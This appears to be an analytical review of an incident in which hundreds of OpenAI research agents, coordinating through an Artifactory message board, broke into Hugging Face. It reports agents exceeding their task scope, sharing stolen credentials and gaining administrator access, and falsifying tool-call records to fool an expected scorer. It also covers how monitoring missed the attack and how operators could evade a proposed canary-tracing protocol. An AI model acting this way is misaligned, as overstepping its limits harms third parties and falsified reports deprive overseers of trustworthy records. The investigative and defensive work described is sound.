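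OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board's significance.

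### From one agent to about 700

Early accounts described a single culprit. Two headlines, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), each refer to one model. In its technical timeline, based on about 17,600 recovered actions, Hugging Face described "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models".

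Part of the confusion comes from counting models instead of instances. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The phrase "one of its models" was therefore nearly accurate about the model, but it didn't indicate how many agents were involved. The agents also shared credentials and tools, which probably made their actions look to the victim like the work of one intruder.

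OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's investigators reached their figures in two steps:

1. **Communicating:** OpenAI searched its transcripts for the location of the main message board, together with the prefix that agents used for messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, which is the basis for the figure of about 1,200 agents.
2. **Taking part:** GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a classifier, looked through the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly intended to help the attack. It identified about 700.

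The definition of taking part is broad enough to include both an agent that searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials and the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly. The figure therefore measures how widely the attack spread among the agents, but not how many of them broke into anything.

The investigators' picture changed a great deal as they got more data:

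| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Nearly complete coverage, and the discovery of falsified records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the vulnerabilities used. A search like this can miss agents that helped without leaving obvious traces. For the third visit, OpenAI used the simpler search for the message board.

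The investigators also had a copy of the board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, the likely author of another six, and neither for the last one.

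METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample supports this reasonably well. If the true share were only 95%, the chance of finding authors for at least 99 of 100 messages would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04.

Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they contained only a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Two of the 100 messages came from an agent that had lost part of its history when its container, the isolated environment it ran in, was reset. In its later reasoning, the agent noted messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. If an investigator had asked about them, it might have honestly denied writing them. A's denial in the deleted-table example could have the same explanation.

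### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. A transcript counts if it contains even one, so the figure doesn't mean that 7% of all recorded actions were false. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the classifier that found the 96 missed some cases the investigators knew about. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. They expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI's set-up had no such check. The investigators found very little reasoning by the agents about hiding anything from people.

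An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls, so on their third visit the investigators added a search for tampering. They also looked for subtler falsification, for large numbers of false entries in one run, and for agents that had deleted or rewritten earlier entries. They found many attempts to rewrite the record but none that succeeded, and they say they can't rule out having missed some.

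Their main argument is that agents would have had to progress a long way from these simple tests to falsification that leaves no trace, and that some intermediate attempts should have been visible. This is plausible, but it depends on a classifier that missed some of the simple cases.

The known falsification casts little doubt on the figure of 700, which rests on long transcripts and thousands of messages. It casts more doubt on a claim about one action by one agent. An investigator should check such a claim against Hugging Face's own records, although the agents had also gained administrator access to some of its systems. Tamper-evident logging wouldn't have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

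The copy of the message board has a different weakness. Agents may have been able to change the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. The investigators saw no successful edits or deletions, but they had no transcripts from the 19th.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The table separates claims about single agents, the group and OpenAI.

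| Claim | Concerns | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials | One agent, as executor | Well supported |
| The break-in would have failed without 38148c | One agent, as cause | Untested |
| About 700 agents took part | The group | Supported, under a broad definition |
| OpenAI was running the agents | The operator | Established |
| OpenAI's test conditions made the break-in more likely | The operator, as cause | Supported by OpenAI's own tests |
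| A particular person at OpenAI should answer for it | Accountability | Unsettled |

The claims about individual agents depend on names that the agents chose, on a board where any agent could post under any name. The investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. They thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage before learning that it was an agent's name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. The investigators became more confident in the names only after they could trace almost any message to its author's transcript.

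METR can therefore say with some confidence that 38148c found the credentials on 10 July, and that an agent called JAN183411 first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day. Whether either agent changed the outcome is a separate question. After 38148c found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, another agent reproduced it and hundreds joined in. Without 38148c, one of the others might have found the same weakness a few hours later. A replay could test this, but the investigators couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

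The agents clearly influenced each other. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. The investigators believe that the group reached some goals no agent could have reached alone, though they didn't run experiments to confirm this. The finding should therefore attribute the break-in to the group and only particular steps to single agents.

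OpenAI is the principal because it started the agents and gave them their tasks. It didn't authorise the attack, since the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target program. But OpenAI's decisions about the test may have helped cause it. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, which suggests that tasks with no apparent solution led agents to look for other routes.

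OpenAI also tested the models under different conditions and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are preliminary, and METR didn't check them. Even so, they are closer to a replay than anything available for a single agent, so the case that OpenAI's set-up was a cause is stronger than the case that 38148c was.

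METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early warnings, so nobody outside the company can say who, if anyone, failed in a duty.

### Limits on scope, time and access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the origin of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response.

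The investigators had to request data from OpenAI instead of taking it directly from its systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that it had removed anything. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. METR states that these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some editing decisions.

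The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. This makes it risky to say which of two agents did something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread through the board, but the estimated times could be wrong.

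The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators read selected passages and left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no specific lie in the analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed one. A model from another company would have been a useful check on the most important findings.

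### Where the two reports differ

The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. The accounts agree on the main events, often to within minutes, but they differ on several points that matter for attribution.

The most serious difference concerns the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. These statements can both be true if the graders and monitors use other logs, or if OpenAI was referring to other runs. But the METR investigators guess that a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they received, in which case the statements conflict. OpenAI could settle this by specifying which logs it meant. Until it does, we can't assume that its monitors had an accurate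 record.

The reports also emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR says they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR used a classifier on 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The evidence shows that both motives were common, but it is weak on which was stronger because nobody checked the labels in detail.

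OpenAI attributes "the principal confirmed Hugging Face compromise chain" to one instance of the research model. METR attributes the early steps to several agents, including 38148c and JAN183411. OpenAI may be referring to a later part of the attack, but it doesn't identify the instance, so readers can't match the two accounts. METR's account is more useful for attribution because it connects specific steps to identified agents.

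The two reports also date the first message about seven hours apart. OpenAI puts the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the start of the main board to about 23:00. Both are probably describing the same agent, which, in METR's account, created test entries about seven hours before it first asked others for help. If so, the reports differ on whether a test entry counts as a message, not on what the agent did.

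### Tracing an unknown agent with a canary

Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations partly because OpenAI happened to report the stolen credentials. *Who Owns This Agent?* uses the incident to argue for a standard way of linking what a victim observes to the logs of the vendor that hosts the agent's model.

The proposed protocol uses a canary, which is distinctive content placed where the unknown agent will read it:

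1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary. It might be a reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to a suspected scam agent.
2. That party notes when the agent reads the content, and sends the canary and a narrow time window to model vendors.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs that it logged during the window.
4. A match leads to a session and the account behind it. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account holder, or release information through a legal process.

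Ordinary users don't have to register their agents or disclose who they are, and the requesting party never sees unrelated sessions.

In the experiments, vendors could recover an exact code whenever it reached the model, but software that extracts or summarises web pages sometimes removed the code first. When a language model did the extraction, the eight best-performing types of visible code each got through more than 60% of the time.

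An operator who wants to avoid detection can reword all incoming text, which destroys an exact code. For such cases, the protocol uses properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. The authorised party secretly chooses *k* properties from a long list, and the vendor reports a match if it detects at least *m* of them. The table gives the results for *k* = 5.

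| Content | *m* | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted replacement | Unmarked inputs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted replacement, the operator knows the whole list and rewrites every listed property it finds. This works well in conversations, where each property appears in few places. But in separate tests on the hacking exercises with more properties, replacement cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9%.

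An operator could instead discard any input with too many listed properties. At the stricter settings tested, the operator would have had to discard 84.0% of ordinary conversations or 45.9% of ordinary web pages to avoid detection this way. A scam agent would be of little use if it ignored most of its victims' replies.

### When a canary would fail

False matches are the main weakness of the property-based version. If 10,000 other sessions were active in the time window (an invented figure), about 1,060 of them would match by chance at the web setting in the table. Requiring all five properties reduces this to about 200, but the vendor then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. The result is a list of candidates for further investigation, and suspending every account on it would punish many innocent people. The web and hacking tests may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the marked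 examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text.

The protocol can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on its own hardware, because no vendor has a log to search. It also fails if the agent never reads the canary, or if the vendor has deleted the relevant logs or is helping the operator. If someone runs an agent through a stolen account, the search leads to the account's owner, who is another victim.

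The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were reading the company's datasets, so it could have planted a canary file with a distinctive name. But it would have had to send the request to every major vendor, since it didn't know whose model was involved. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal research runs, whereas the protocol is designed for calls linked to customer accounts. With those arrangements in place, Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI while the attack was still going on.

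A canary match would not have shown which agent broke in. The agents copied thousands of files to their message board, so a canary from one stolen dataset could have appeared in hundreds of transcripts, including those of agents that had never contacted Hugging Face. A match could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but identifying the individual agents would still have required the transcripts.
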